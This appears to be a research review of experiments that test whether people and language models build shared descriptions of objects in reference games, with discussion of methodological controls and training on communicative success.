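By early 2026, the evidence on whether two models could develop a shared way of describing objects was contradictory. *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (Zhao and Conwell, 2025) tested pairs of five earlier models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Their accuracy stayed between 10% and 30%, while people playing the same game improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds. In later tests, GPT-5 pairs rose to 99% accuracy with tangrams, but GPT-5.2 pairs declined with baskets.

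The two research groups worked together to find out why. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, June 2026) reports 40 games between copies of the same model, either GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5. All the games used baskets, fixed roles and five rounds. They differed mainly in the speaker's instructions. An "implicit" prompt, based on the one from the basket study, gave a general principle, "Be concise but informative". An "explicit" prompt, based on the humanlike one from the tangram study, told the speaker to use a word or short phrase after a few rounds and added "SERIOUSLY-in later rounds just 1-2 words".

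| Model | Words per round, implicit prompt | Words per round, explicit prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,251 | about 465 | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 710 | about 173 | 75.6% |

With the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5 soon settled on labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". Its descriptions of all 12 baskets shrank from a total of 59 words in the first round to 33 in the fifth. By then, lexical overlap was 1.00 and accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions and was 92.5% accurate in the last round. Failures tended to come from labels that fitted several baskets, such as "dark round basket". With the implicit prompt, both models kept sending full descriptions and asking for confirmation.

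The researchers conclude that the prompt explains the earlier disagreement. This seems right for message length, though the two original studies hardly disagreed about it, since GPT-5 pairs had cut only two words from their descriptions until Jones and colleagues told them to be brief. These models, at least, shorten their messages when directly told to, but not when given only a general principle of concision.

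The implicit prompt was not a pure test of that principle, because it also told the speaker to describe distinctive features, to encourage the listener to confirm each placement before moving on, and to list before each message the other baskets the listener might confuse with the target. A model that wrote a full description every time was following most of these instructions. The explicit prompt told the speaker that its partner had to wait half a second for every character. This gave the model a reason to save words, which people have without being told. A fairer test of whether a model can infer the need for brevity might mention the waiting time but leave out the instruction to use one or two words.

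The shortening that results from such an order is also weak evidence of a conceptual pact. In people, a short description is informative because the speaker chose to rely on something the listener had accepted. A speaker under orders would shorten anyway. And since both players were copies of one model, they might have understood a label like "bunny red eye" without any history together. (Lexical overlap does not settle this, because *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* found that models share wording even with partners they never played with.)

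### The missing pictures

The prompt does not explain why the two studies also disagreed about accuracy. In the basket study, GPT-5.2 pairs became steadily less accurate. In the follow-up, accuracy was high in all four conditions, including the one with GPT-5.2 and the implicit prompt. Something else must have changed, most likely how the program presented the pictures.

In the original study, the prompt began with the instructions, followed by the speaker's picture of the current 12 baskets and then the written conversation from all the rounds so far. By the fourth round, three rounds of messages about the same baskets in other orders separated the picture from the point where the model had to describe it. The prompt also had no pictures from those earlier rounds, so the model had the text describing basket 3 as a picnic basket with an open lid, but had no way to determine which basket that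 was or whether the listener had placed it correctly.

Zeng, Paige and colleagues rebuilt this part of the program. They added a picture of the results to each past round, with correct placements marked in green and wrong ones in red. They put the current picture last, just before the model's next message, and labeled it with its round. The listener's picture now included the listener's progress, which the program had previously passed on as a line of code. They also added written reminders for both players not to carry over old position numbers.

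This makes missing visual memory a plausible cause of the earlier decline. People who played the basket game could remember what the baskets looked like and which ones had caused trouble. GPT-5.2 had a perfect record of the words but none of the images. Players need both to build common ground about a basket, since a phrase like "the picnic one from before" is useless to a player who cannot connect it to a picture. GPT-5.2's errors also fit this explanation. It increasingly described the wrong baskets, as a model would if it confused the current order with an earlier one.

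But the follow-up changed too many things at once to show whether visual memory made the difference. Moving the current picture to the end might have been enough without any past pictures, or the warnings about old position numbers might have accounted for most of the effect. The new instructions also told the listener to treat its earlier wrong picks as evidence. To separate these causes, the researchers could rerun the original game with GPT-5.2 in four versions: with the past pictures added, with the current picture moved to the end, with both changes, and with neither.

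With the pictures restored, the models still did not shorten their descriptions under the implicit prompt, so missing pictures also cannot explain everything. The follow-up included no people, so it did not test whether the repairs would prevent the collapse from 85% when GPT-5.2 spoke to a person. The repairs would probably help, because describing the wrong basket was one of the main causes. It is unknown whether any gap would remain, and that result matters most to the argument about shared understanding. In discussing the study's limits, Zeng, Paige and colleagues add that early short descriptions could even harm a partner who sees the object differently.

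### Seeing and asking

Listeners sometimes fail before any common ground is involved because they cannot match a good description to a picture. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) tried to separate this skill from the ability to ask for missing information. In August 2026, they tested eight models as listeners on four sets of pictures, including the baskets from Zeng and colleagues and a set of twelve tangrams. The descriptions came from the first rounds of successful games between people. GPT-5.4 played the speaker and answered questions based on those descriptions.

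In one condition, the listener received a full description and had to choose at once. In another, it could also ask questions. A third gave it only one uninformative detail to start with, and a fourth gave it nothing, so it had to find the target through yes-or-no questions. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models across all the pictures:

| Listener | Description only | Description and questions | One detail and questions | Questions only |
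|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 69.4% | 65.5% | 43.2% |

On tangrams, GPT-5.5 was 40.5 points less accurate than human listeners even in its best condition, and GPT-5.4 was 42.9 points less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 6 points less accurate, which was not a significant difference. Both of the main human-AI experiments used GPT models, so their results may partly reflect how well those models recognize odd shapes. A person playing tangrams with Gemini might do much better, but nobody seems to have tried this yet.

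The models also did better with descriptions written by GPT-5.4 than with human ones. Wang and Rambow take this to mean that human descriptions pose a distinct challenge for models, but the AI descriptions may simply have been more complete. In the basket study, people also did slightly better with AI descriptions, getting 85% right in the first round with GPT-5.2's and 80% with other people's.

Asking questions was a separate difficulty. All eight models asked the most questions when they had no description, and all did worse than when they received one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 30 points lower. The study had no human results for this condition, so it cannot show that models are unusually bad at it. People would probably also find it hard to identify a tangram through yes-or-no questions. The evidence on correcting mistakes is clearer. The models changed an earlier pick only 49 times,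 in fewer than 2% of cases. Of these changes, 26 corrected an error, 5 introduced one and 18 replaced one wrong answer with another.

### Repairs in a puzzle

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) looked more closely at what happens after a misunderstanding. Forty people each solved a practice puzzle and then four more with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. One player, the helper, could see a pattern of four decorated pieces, and the other, the worker, had to pick those pieces out of 24 and put them in the right places. The same pieces came back in a new arrangement in each puzzle, so a pair could save effort by agreeing on names for them. The players exchanged messages, and in half the games the helper also received a picture of the worker's progress.

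Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the helper could see the worker's progress, but they did not improve over the four puzzles in either version.

The transcripts suggest why. In one game, GPT-4.1 placed a cream piece with horizontal lines, and the person told it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. GPT-4.1 placed the piece the same way in the next puzzle, and the person had to repeat the correction. In another game, the person was the worker and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the person's progress and went on to the next instruction. It could have asked the person to describe what they had placed, which is the kind of check that conversational grounding depends on.

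Earlier studies of human pairs found that people usually talk more to compensate when neither player can see a mistake. The pairs with GPT-4.1 instead asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer repairs when the helper could not see the worker's progress. Poelitz and colleagues speculate that people stopped asking because GPT-4.1 did not use the answers. They did not test human pairs on this puzzle, so part of the difference may come from typing or from the task.

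People adopted GPT-4.1's terms more than it adopted theirs. Most of the phrases that people used for the pieces also appeared in GPT-4.1's messages, whereas GPT-4.1 used many phrases that people never did. These proportions exaggerate the asymmetry because GPT-4.1 wrote much more. Suppose it used 40 different phrases, the person used 10, and they had 8 in common. Then 80% of the person's phrases would be shared but only 20% of the model's, even if neither had copied the other.

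The piece numbers are better evidence. GPT-4.1 needed a number for each piece to move it on the board, and it used these numbers in its messages, for example calling a yellow checkerboard piece "ID 10". People first learned of the numbers this way, and some then began to write instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0" or asked the model for a list. They were clearly adapting to their partner to be understood. GPT-4.1 kept adding a full description to the number, so the new terms did not save people much reading. The agreement on numbers also has little to do with how either player saw the pieces, since a number works equally well for a spiral and a checkerboard.

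### Groups of people and models

People may adapt to models even when they are also playing with other people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put 24 players in a group and paired them at random for 40 rounds. Some of the players were copies of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025. In each round, both partners described the same tangram, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Nobody had to pick out a figure from a partner's description, so the experiment measured whether wording converged but didn't test whether partners understood each other.

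When an eighth of the players were models, the group converged slightly more than a group of people alone. With a third or half, it converged less, and with three quarters it converged strongly again, but on a different kind of description. On a scale from 0 to 1 for reliance on analogy, the final descriptions averaged 0.80 in the group with the fewest models and 0.05 in the group with the most. The first group described a sitting rabbit, and the second described triangles and squares. In every group that was at least one third models, people moved towards the models' wording more than the models moved towards theirs.

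The contrast between analogy and geometry appears in a Chinese open model as well as in GPT-5. The exact proportions are less reliable. When models made up an eighth of the players, the analysis covered only three models, all from one group of 24, and groups of people can differ a lot by chance. Chen and colleagues think the models influenced people because they started with similar descriptions and changed them little. A weaker version of Qwen, which was less consistent from round to round, influenced people less.

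### What people thought of their partners

People much preferred playing with other people. In the basket study, they gave human partners average ratings between 4.25 and 4.88 out of 5 for qualities such as capability, helpfulness and adaptability. Almost all their ratings of GPT-5.2 were below 3. People who listened to GPT-5.2's descriptions rated the collaboration's improvement over time at 2.1, compared with 4.9 for people who listened to another person. In the tangram study, people also rated human partners higher for being helpful, taking their perspective, using shared history and adapting to them.

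Players in the basket study could usually tell whether their partner was a human or an AI. On a scale from 0 ("definitely AI") to 100 ("definitely human"), they rated human partners 77 and GPT-5.2 about 13. Zeng and colleagues suggest that if people recognised GPT-5.2 by its failure to build common ground, that failure caused it to fail the Turing test.

The second tangram experiment suggests that people relied on a more superficial cue, the style of the messages. GPT-5 passed as human with 12% of its partners when given its original prompt and 59% when given the humanlike prompt, compared with 84% for actual people. Accuracy had improved only slightly, so the change in people's judgement must have come mostly from the shorter, more casual messages. A person's belief that a partner is human is poor evidence that the two understand each other.

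Believing that a partner is an AI could still affect how well a pair does, because people may try less hard with a machine. Chen and colleagues asked players how willing they would be to adopt a partner's description. Willingness was about half a point lower on a five-point scale when players thought the partner was an AI, even after allowing for how similar the descriptions were. This reluctance might explain some of the shortfall in human-AI pairs, but it cannot easily explain all of it. More than half of the people who played with the humanlike GPT-5 took it for a person, and those pairs still did much worse than pairs of people.

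### Models released since mid-2026

The newest model in any of these experiments with people is GPT-5.2, released in 2025. A search of research papers up to early December 2026 found no experiment in which a person and a model released since mid-2026 describe unnamed objects to each other. The search did not cover every new model by name, so such an experiment may exist. Results changed considerably between the models that Zhao and Conwell tested and GPT-5, so today's models may score differently too.

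The closest result is about timing rather than describing objects. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (November 2026) tested how well people and models, including GPT-6, coordinated their moves with partners that followed fixed rules. Only people became more successful over the game with all five types of partner. They showed signs of forming a convention with two of the types, while no single model did so with more than one. This suggests that models were still relatively weak at adapting to a partner in late 2026. But the game required no words, and a player who is slow to learn a partner's timing might still be good at finding a description that the partner understands.

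## Tests of what the agreement depends on

By the end of Jones and colleagues' tangram game, two copies of GPT-5 picked the right figure 99% of the time and reused most of the wording of earlier descriptions. The copies may have built on descriptions they had already accepted from each other, as people do. Or their identical training may have led them to the same descriptions, in which case any other copy would have been just as good a partner. Or their messages, at 56 words each, may have been so long that some wording was bound to repeat. The agreement is a conceptual pact only if it depends on the pair's history. Researchers can test this by removing one possible cause at a time and checking whether the agreement remains.

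### Pairs made of players who never met

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, a study from June 2026, uses a control that removes the shared history. The researchers compared 42 pairs of people, whose spoken games came from the existing KTH Tangrams corpus, with 45 pairs of GPT-5 players. The board showed 20 coloured tangram pieces, with the target highlighted for the speaker. Players swapped roles after a correct pick, which earned a point. A wrong pick lost two points, and the round continued. GPT-5 could not click on a piece, so each piece had a two-letter tag for the listener to name. The program stopped the game if a speaker gave away the target's tag.

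The researchers then made pseudo-pairs by combining rounds from different games. For each round in which pair A described a piece, a program did the following:

1. It looked for rounds in which pair B described the same piece, no more than two rounds earlier or later in its own game.
2. It required a similar number of turns and the same outcome, but dropped these requirements, in that order, if no round met them.
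3. It joined the closest match to pair A's round and did not use that match again.

This keeps the task, the target and the stage of the game the same. Both players in a pseudo-pair also have experience referring to the target, but they have never communicated with each other about it.

In the study, a turn counts as shared if it contains a phrase that both players used. Near-equivalents such as "angular piece" and "angular shape" count as the same phrase. In real pairs of people, about one turn in five was shared. The odds of a turn being shared were 6.85 times as high as in human pseudo-pairs, so a rate of 20% in real pairs would correspond to about 3.5% in pseudo-pairs. For GPT-5, an average of 97.9% of turns were shared in real pairs and 98.2% in pseudo-pairs. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 players succeed without forming conceptual pacts.

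### How much the pseudo-pairs show

Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to appear. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words or parts of words, compared with about 7 for people. Suppose each word has a 5% chance of belonging to a shared phrase, independently of the others. A 7-word turn would then contain a shared phrase 30% of the time, and a 59-word turn 95% of the time. If a common history doubled the chance to 10%, the rate for short turns would rise to 52%, which is easy to detect, but the rate for long turns only to 99.8%.

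Other figures in the study suggest that the measure may have missed an effect of history. Real GPT-5 pairs had about 3.4 different shared phrases per round, and pseudo-pairs had about 2.2. This comparison is not quite fair, because the real games were longer and gave phrases more chances to recur. But real pairs also reused phrases somewhat more in the middle of the game. The odds ratio for GPT-5 was 1.26, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.61, so the data fit either no effect of history or a modest one, but not an effect as large as the one in humans.

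The human gap may also be slightly too large. All the GPT-5 pairs worked through the same 80 boards from different starting points. The program matched their rounds on the exact piece but matched human rounds only on the piece's outline. One person might have described an orange dinosaur and the other a green one, in which case they could not have shared the colour word. They could still have shared "dinosaur", so this probably explains only a small part of the difference.

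GPT-5 players also had few chances to form a pact. Their games lasted about 20 rounds on average, and each piece that came up was the target only 1.7 times, compared with 3.9 times in human games. But by the second time a piece came up, people's descriptions had already shrunk from 29 words to 15, while GPT-5's had shrunk only from 72 to 69.

According to the study, GPT-5's failures were concentrated late in the games, when players should benefit most from their history. The failures were probably just the rule violations that ended the games, since every game ended when a speaker gave away a tag, and 45 of the 905 rounds failed, exactly one per pair. If so, the 95% success rate understates how reliably GPT-5 listeners found the right piece.

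The study had no human-AI pairs, but researchers could apply the same control to existing transcripts. A gap between real and pseudo-pairs would not prove that the model had adapted, because the person could produce the gap just by copying the model's terms. Researchers would also have to record who used each phrase first. The control would be especially useful for the very short labels that GPT-5.5 produced when its prompt demanded them. If separate pairs all arrived at "bunny red eye", the label would probably come more from the model's training than from each pair's earlier conversation.

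### Objects the pair never discussed

People who agree to call a figure "the waiter" may have agreed only on a name, or they may also have come to see the figure in the same way, which should affect how they describe similar figures. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 pairs of people.

The researchers grouped tangrams in threes that looked alike, such as three walking figures. Before the game, each person worked alone to describe two figures from every group. The pair then played a reference game with the remaining figure from each group. Five of these were the target in every block, and five were the target only once. Afterwards, the partners described the original figures again, without being able to reply to each other or getting any feedback. The researchers measured how similar the partners' descriptions were in meaning,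 using a model that turns text into lists of numbers.

After the game, partners' descriptions of the figures they had never discussed were slightly more alike, by 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. This supports the idea that the agreement had spread, but practice could have the same effect. Playing a reference game teaches people which descriptions work, so even people who hadn't played together might describe the figures more alike afterwards. Comparing each person's descriptions with those of people in other pairs would help to rule this out.

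A pact should also spread more from figures that the pair discussed five times than from figures discussed once. The difference was in the expected direction but not significant. Ji and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 15.5, which they interpret as strong evidence for the difference. That number is almost exactly the odds implied by their 94% probability that the effect goes in the predicted direction (0.94/0.06), so it seems to compare the predicted direction with the opposite one rather than an effect with no effect.

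A person and a model could take the same test. Suppose they settle on "the waiter" as the name for a figure, and each then describes a similar figure alone. If the person writes "another waiter" and the model lists a triangle and two squares, their agreement covered little more than one picture. If both write "another waiter", and neither described it that way before the game, they have probably come to group the figures in a similar way.

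The 2026 human-AI experiments with tangrams and baskets used the same objects throughout. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, people and Llama 3 70B labelled 12 new stimuli at the end, but these were new combinations of familiar shapes, colours and numbers, so they tested only whether the vocabulary had reusable parts. In simulations with pairs of language models, Kouwenhoven found that more structured vocabularies extended more reliably to new combinations.

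*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) includes a partial test of the same kind. Four open models read the messages from human games with 12 tangrams and picked each target. They reached about 80% accuracy when the record included earlier rounds about the target. When the researchers removed those rounds but kept the rest of the same game, accuracy was low. Knowing how a pair talked about the other 11 figures evidently helped little. No human group did this version, and people might have struggled too, since the other figures were not chosen to resemble the target.

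### Listeners who took no part

An overhearer hears a conversation but cannot influence it. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic experiment, which Michael Schober and Herbert Clark published in 1989. Listeners who could talk to the speaker matched the cards almost perfectly. Overhearers who heard every word were about 80% accurate in the first round and 90% in the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round were only 68% to 73% accurate, although they could pause the recording. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on both hearing the earlier conversation and being able to take part.

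Outsiders can still understand a lot. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, a study by Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, people read single exchanges from other people's games and picked the right tangram out of 12 62% of the time, compared with 8% by guessing. They did only slightly worse with descriptions from the last round than with those from the first. Descriptions that resembled what other pairs said were much easier to understand.

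The researchers then selected ten games with unusually private descriptions and had new participants read a whole game, either in order or shuffled. Reading in order roughly doubled the odds of a correct pick, and having played in the original game multiplied them by a further 4.35. For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, the first effect alone would raise accuracy to about 84% and the second alone to about 91%. Boyce and colleagues point out that the original players may also have tried harder.

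People playing with GPT-5 improved from 54% to about 70% with ten tangrams. Readers with no shared history scored 62% with 12 tangrams, although the figures were different and the descriptions were written for people. A pair could therefore score about as well as the human-AI pairs mostly through ordinary English, so the improvement during the game is better evidence of a shared history than the final score.

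In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested seven vision-language models as overhearers, using recordings made in 2001 of ten pairs of students matching pictures of dogs and baskets. The recordings had never been published, so the models could not have seen them in training. The students had matched every picture correctly. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched between 46% and 77% correctly, depending on the round and the pictures. The three open models never exceeded 43%. None of the seven improved consistently as it read more of a pair's conversation, and telling GPT-4o the correct answers after each round made no significant difference.

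Part of GPT-4o's difficulty was following a long transcript. When it received one description at a time, its first-round accuracy with dogs rose by 16 percentage points. The study had no human overhearers, and the students' perfect score is too strict a standard because the student listeners could ask questions. Newer models may do considerably better. In August 2026, Wang and Rambow found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as accurate as human listeners on tangrams.

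Overhearing a conversation is closer to taking part in it for a model than for a person. GPT-5.2's parameters do not change during a game, so whatever it has learned about its partner is in the record it receives. A new copy given the same record would be in the same position as the copy that played, except that it would not have influenced the conversation. A more useful test would give the new copy only the latest description. If it did as well as the copy with the full record, the history would not have helped the model understand that description.

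### Similar scores and different errors

Two listeners who both score 80% may still fail on different descriptions. Tan and colleagues compared the share of people who understood each description with the probability a model gave to the right figure. When both people and models read the games in order, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.27. The correlation between two halves of the human sample was only 0.42, so even people were not very consistent, but they were clearly more like each other than the models were like them.

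The correlation rose to between 0.55 and 0.61 when the researchers drew messages at random from different games. This may not mean that the models were more humanlike in this condition, because they had no human comparison here and the researchers averaged over many orders, which reduces noise.

Models fell furthest behind people when a description mentioned body parts, such as "leg" or "arm", or used certain words for position, such as "behind". The gap was no larger than usual for descriptions with "triangle", "square" or "person". This suggests that the models had particular trouble seeing part of a tangram as something else, such as a triangle as a foot. Similarly, when producing descriptions, people tended to use analogies, while GPT-5 tended to describe the geometry.

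The researchers also ran the task without the pictures. All four models then began at or near chance, and three generally did worse than with the pictures, but Llama 3.2 did better in most conditions. It must have relied mainly on matching each new description to earlier ones, which was possible because the record gave the correct answer for every past round. Such matching is the simplest rival explanation for GPT-5's 99%, and removing the pictures from the last block of a game would test it directly.

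An unusual pattern of errors makes cooperation harder, even though it is not by itself a failure to understand by Millière and Rathkopf's standard. A speaker who knows which descriptions confuse people can add a detail to prevent the confusion, but this will not work if different descriptions confuse the model.

### Words that sound round

People can sometimes guess what a new word means from its sound. In the bouba-kiki effect, most people match "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a pointed one. Partners who share this tendency have an advantage when they invent signals, because they already associate some signals with certain meanings. Researchers have therefore used the effect to test whether models link words to shapes the way people do.

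Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, found strong signs of the kiki-bouba effect in CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They compared the models' representations of made-up words with those of adjectives for round and sharp things. In 2024, Iida and Funakura applied the same method to Japanese models and did not find the effect, although Japanese speakers show it strongly. The method may detect regularities in a language's vocabulary rather than the effect itself. For example, people tend to hear a *p* as sharp, but Japanese has many words with *p* for round things, such as *pocha-pocha* ("chubby").

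*Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025) reports tests closer to the human ones. Two versions of CLIP had to match both a round and a jagged shape to suitable labels. They succeeded about 80% of the time with English adjectives, but mostly performed at chance with made-up words. In another test, the researchers put the two shapes side by side and estimated which parts of the image contributed most to CLIP's score. These were often the background or the centre of a shape, rather than its curves or corners.

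These tests used written words, but the effect comes from speech. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, played recordings to eight models. Three results for Gemini 3.5 Flash, tested in 2026, are especially informative:

| Task | Gemini 3.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| Match spoken "bouba" to the round shape | 100% | 81% |
| Match spoken "kiki" to the pointed shape | 100% | 62% |
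| Rate 536 other made-up words (correlation with people's average ratings) | 0.39 | 0.84 (highest expected) |

Gemini matched the famous words "bouba" and "kiki" perfectly, but its ratings of unfamiliar words agreed only weakly with people's. Tsai and colleagues think it probably recognised the famous pair from its training. Similarly, GPT-Audio-1.5 always called "bouba" round and "kiki" pointed in English, but the correlation with people's ratings for other words was only 0.23. A researcher who tested only the two famous words would have concluded that both models heard them as people do.

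The difficulty seems to lie in hearing, since the shape ratings from Gemini and the three open models that accept images closely matched people's, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. People's ratings of the words depended most on spectral tilt, or how a sound's energy is spread between low and high frequencies. None of the models relied on it to a similar extent.

The researchers also looked inside Qwen3-Omni, whose ratings of the words were closest to people's, using the logit lens, a method that converts the model's internal state at each layer into a prediction of its answer. For shapes, the predictions for low-rated and high-rated items were clearly separated from about the 40th layer onward. For spoken words, they stayed mixed until almost the last layer. The earlier layers may still contain information about how round a word sounds, because the logit lens detects only information that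 is already in the form of an answer.

### Whether partners need similar representations

Kouwenhoven concludes from the games with Llama 3 70B that a person and a model can agree on a word without representing its meaning in the same way. Pairs in these games built a working vocabulary, although the two players may have represented it completely differently. He argues that researchers can set aside how meanings are represented and focus on repeated interaction and communicative success.

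Agents can also have similar representations without sharing a meaning that people would recognise. The simulated agents that could communicate about noise had representations much closer to each other's than to the images they were supposed to describe. Partners also don't have to think alike in every respect. In an experiment in Kouwenhoven's thesis, pairs of people built a signalling system more successfully when they differed in how much they needed structure. That result concerns a personality trait in 23 pairs, so it provides little evidence about how people represent meanings.

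Similarity becomes more important when a pair meets something new. For example, suppose a model takes "wopa" to mean the basket with the longest ears, while its partner uses it to mean "rabbit". The two agree until a long-eared donkey appears.

Whether such a pair shared a meaning at first depends on the theory of meaning. If meaning is use, they shared it in the cases where they used the word the same way. If meaning is mostly conceptual role, as Piantadosi and Hill argue, they shared it only if their concepts were related in similar ways, though the representations could differ in physical or numerical form. On either view, comparing representations is useful mainly for predicting where two partners will later disagree. Researchers would then have to test the prediction with new objects.

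### Rival explanations and their controls

Researchers have tried most of these controls on people or models separately, but rarely on a person and a model playing together. The last column of the table covers the human-AI games with Llama 3 70B, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

| Observed success | Rival explanation | Control that separates them | Done with human-AI pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners keep using the same wording | Long messages make some overlap almost certain | Pseudo-pairs, with shared wording counted per word | Not reported |
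| Two copies of a model understand each other | They had the same training | Replace one copy with a person | Yes; with GPT-5, final accuracy was about 70% instead of 99% |
| A listener improves over the rounds | It matches new wording to old wording without using the pictures | Remove the pictures, or reword the descriptions | Not reported |
| A listener understands a short description | Ordinary English is enough to guess the target | Show the description to someone who never played | Not reported |
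| A pair agrees about the objects it discussed | The label covers only those objects | Test similar objects that the pair never discussed | Partly; Llama 3 70B and people labelled new combinations of familiar attributes |
| Both players pick the same objects | They rely on different features | Compare their errors, and add distractors that separate the features | Not reported |
| A model matches a made-up word to the shape that people choose | It remembers a famous example | Use unfamiliar words | Not reported; researchers tested people and models separately |

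## Training models on communicative success

When people played with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the models adapted to their partners less than people did, but the experiments could not establish why. One possible reason is that ordinary training does not reward a model for getting a partner to understand it in few words. Training on human ratings may even discourage this, since it tends to make answers longer. Researchers can test this explanation by rewarding a model for brief, successful communication. If the model then adapts as people do, the reward is enough to produce the behaviour, although other kinds of training might produce it too.

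### A listener that learns from one person

Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, used a small network trained to caption photographs to build a listener that kept learning from its current partner. In each game, a person described four similar photographs, such as four cats, six times each. The researchers chose sets that the network could hardly tell apart.

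After each turn, the program gave the network the right answer and adjusted its weights to make the person's description more likely for the target, make it less likely for the other three photographs, and keep the network's captions for unrelated photographs close to what they had been. It also trained the network on parts of the description. After "two men are sitting on a bench", for example, the network learned to connect "two men" and "a bench" with the target, so that it could identify the target from a shorter description later.

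With 57 people as speakers, the network's accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of this improvement came from the network's own learning rather than from people finding descriptions it already understood, because a copy that did not learn stayed only slightly above chance on the same messages. But the network saw only four photographs and received the right answer after every turn, so it may have learned little more than which words went with which picture.

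Learning from one partner can also make a model worse at handling other people's language. The network's accuracy on other sets of photographs fell by 10% without the adjustment that preserved its old captions, and by 2% with it. Current chat models mostly avoid this problem because their weights do not change during a conversation.

### How two agents drift away from English

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, replaced the human partner with a second network. The players saw two cartoon scenes of children called Mike and Jenny, and the speaker described one of them. Most of the speakers had learned English from captions that people had written. They then received rewards when a listener network, which was learning at the same time, picked the right scene. Afterwards, the researchers showed the speakers' messages to people. The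 table gives results for pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would score 50%:

| Speaker's training | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with invented signals | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward, with a penalty for departing from the captions | 79% | 69% |
| Captions, then reward only for choosing among its own captions | 83% | 86% |

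Rewarding the captioning network directly made it better at communicating with its partner, a listener network, but worse at communicating with people. Researchers call this language drift. Sometimes the grammar broke down, as in "it is camping camping". Sometimes a word changed its meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. The least obvious kind of drift left both grammar and literal meaning intact. For example, one speaker said "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. The listener network still picked the correct scene, but a person could only guess.

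For example, suppose Mike has a hat and stands on grass in two scenes, one bright and one dark. The speaker can mention either the hat or the grass, but neither distinguishes the scenes. By chance, the listener starts out picking the bright scene 55% of the time when it hears about the hat and 50% of the time when it hears about the grass. When the target is bright, mentioning the hat is therefore rewarded slightly more often, so the speaker does it more. When the target is dark, mentioning the grass is rewarded more often. The listener now hears about the hat mostly when the target is bright, so it learns to pick the bright scene more often when the hat is mentioned. The two changes reinforce each other until the pair succeeds every time, with "Mike has a hat" meaning "the bright one".

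A penalty for bad English would not prevent this, because both sentences are ordinary and true. Lazaridou and colleagues confirmed this with a speaker that could only choose among captions people had written for the target. As they let more parts of the two networks learn from the reward, success with the trained listener rose from 88% to 96%, while success with people fell from 92% to 88%.

The two networks have coordinated perfectly well by the standard of Lewis's signalling game, and the researchers compare their private meanings to conceptual pacts. The problem is that people don't share those meanings. When Hawkins and colleagues' listener adapted to a person, the same flexibility brought it closer to human usage.

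One remedy is to train the listener on human captions, then keep it fixed while the speaker trains. This raised human success from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the penalty, still slightly below the 78% it could have achieved with captions alone. Fixing the listener prevents the two models from developing a private code together, but the speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's mistakes.

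### Rewarding short messages that work

Success alone gives a speaker no reason to be brief. In *From Partners to Populations*, Hawkins and colleagues model a human speaker as balancing success against effort. The value of using description *u* for object *o* is

U(u, o) = (1 − w) × log L(o | u) − w × c(u),

where L(o | u) is the probability that the listener picks *o* after hearing *u*, c(u) is the cost of the description, and *w* is the weight the speaker gives to cost. Suppose cost is the number of words and *w* is 0.1. With some made-up probabilities for the listener's picks, the values might be as follows:

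| Description | Words | First round: L | First round: value | Later round: L | Later round: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand | 8 | 0.90 | −0.89 | 0.98 | −0.82 |
| martini | 1 | 0.20 | −1.55 | 0.95 | −0.15 |

The long description is better until the listener knows what the short one refers to, so the speaker shortens it without any rule about shortening. If *w* were 0, the speaker would always choose the long description, and if only brevity mattered, the speaker would choose "martini" even in the first round.

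Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained speakers on a similar principle, mainly using Google's Gemma 3 12B. In simulated games with four pictures, the speaker produced four candidate descriptions of each target, and a listener model picked a picture based on each one. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked to every candidate that was longer or had failed. This avoids having to choose a value for *w*, but it always favors a description that worked over one that failed, even if the failed one was much shorter.

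Suppose "the dog" fails, while "the dog on the red sofa" and "the dog lying on the red sofa by the window" both work. The combined objective favours the shorter of the two that work. Training on success alone would not distinguish between them, and training on brevity alone would favour "the dog".

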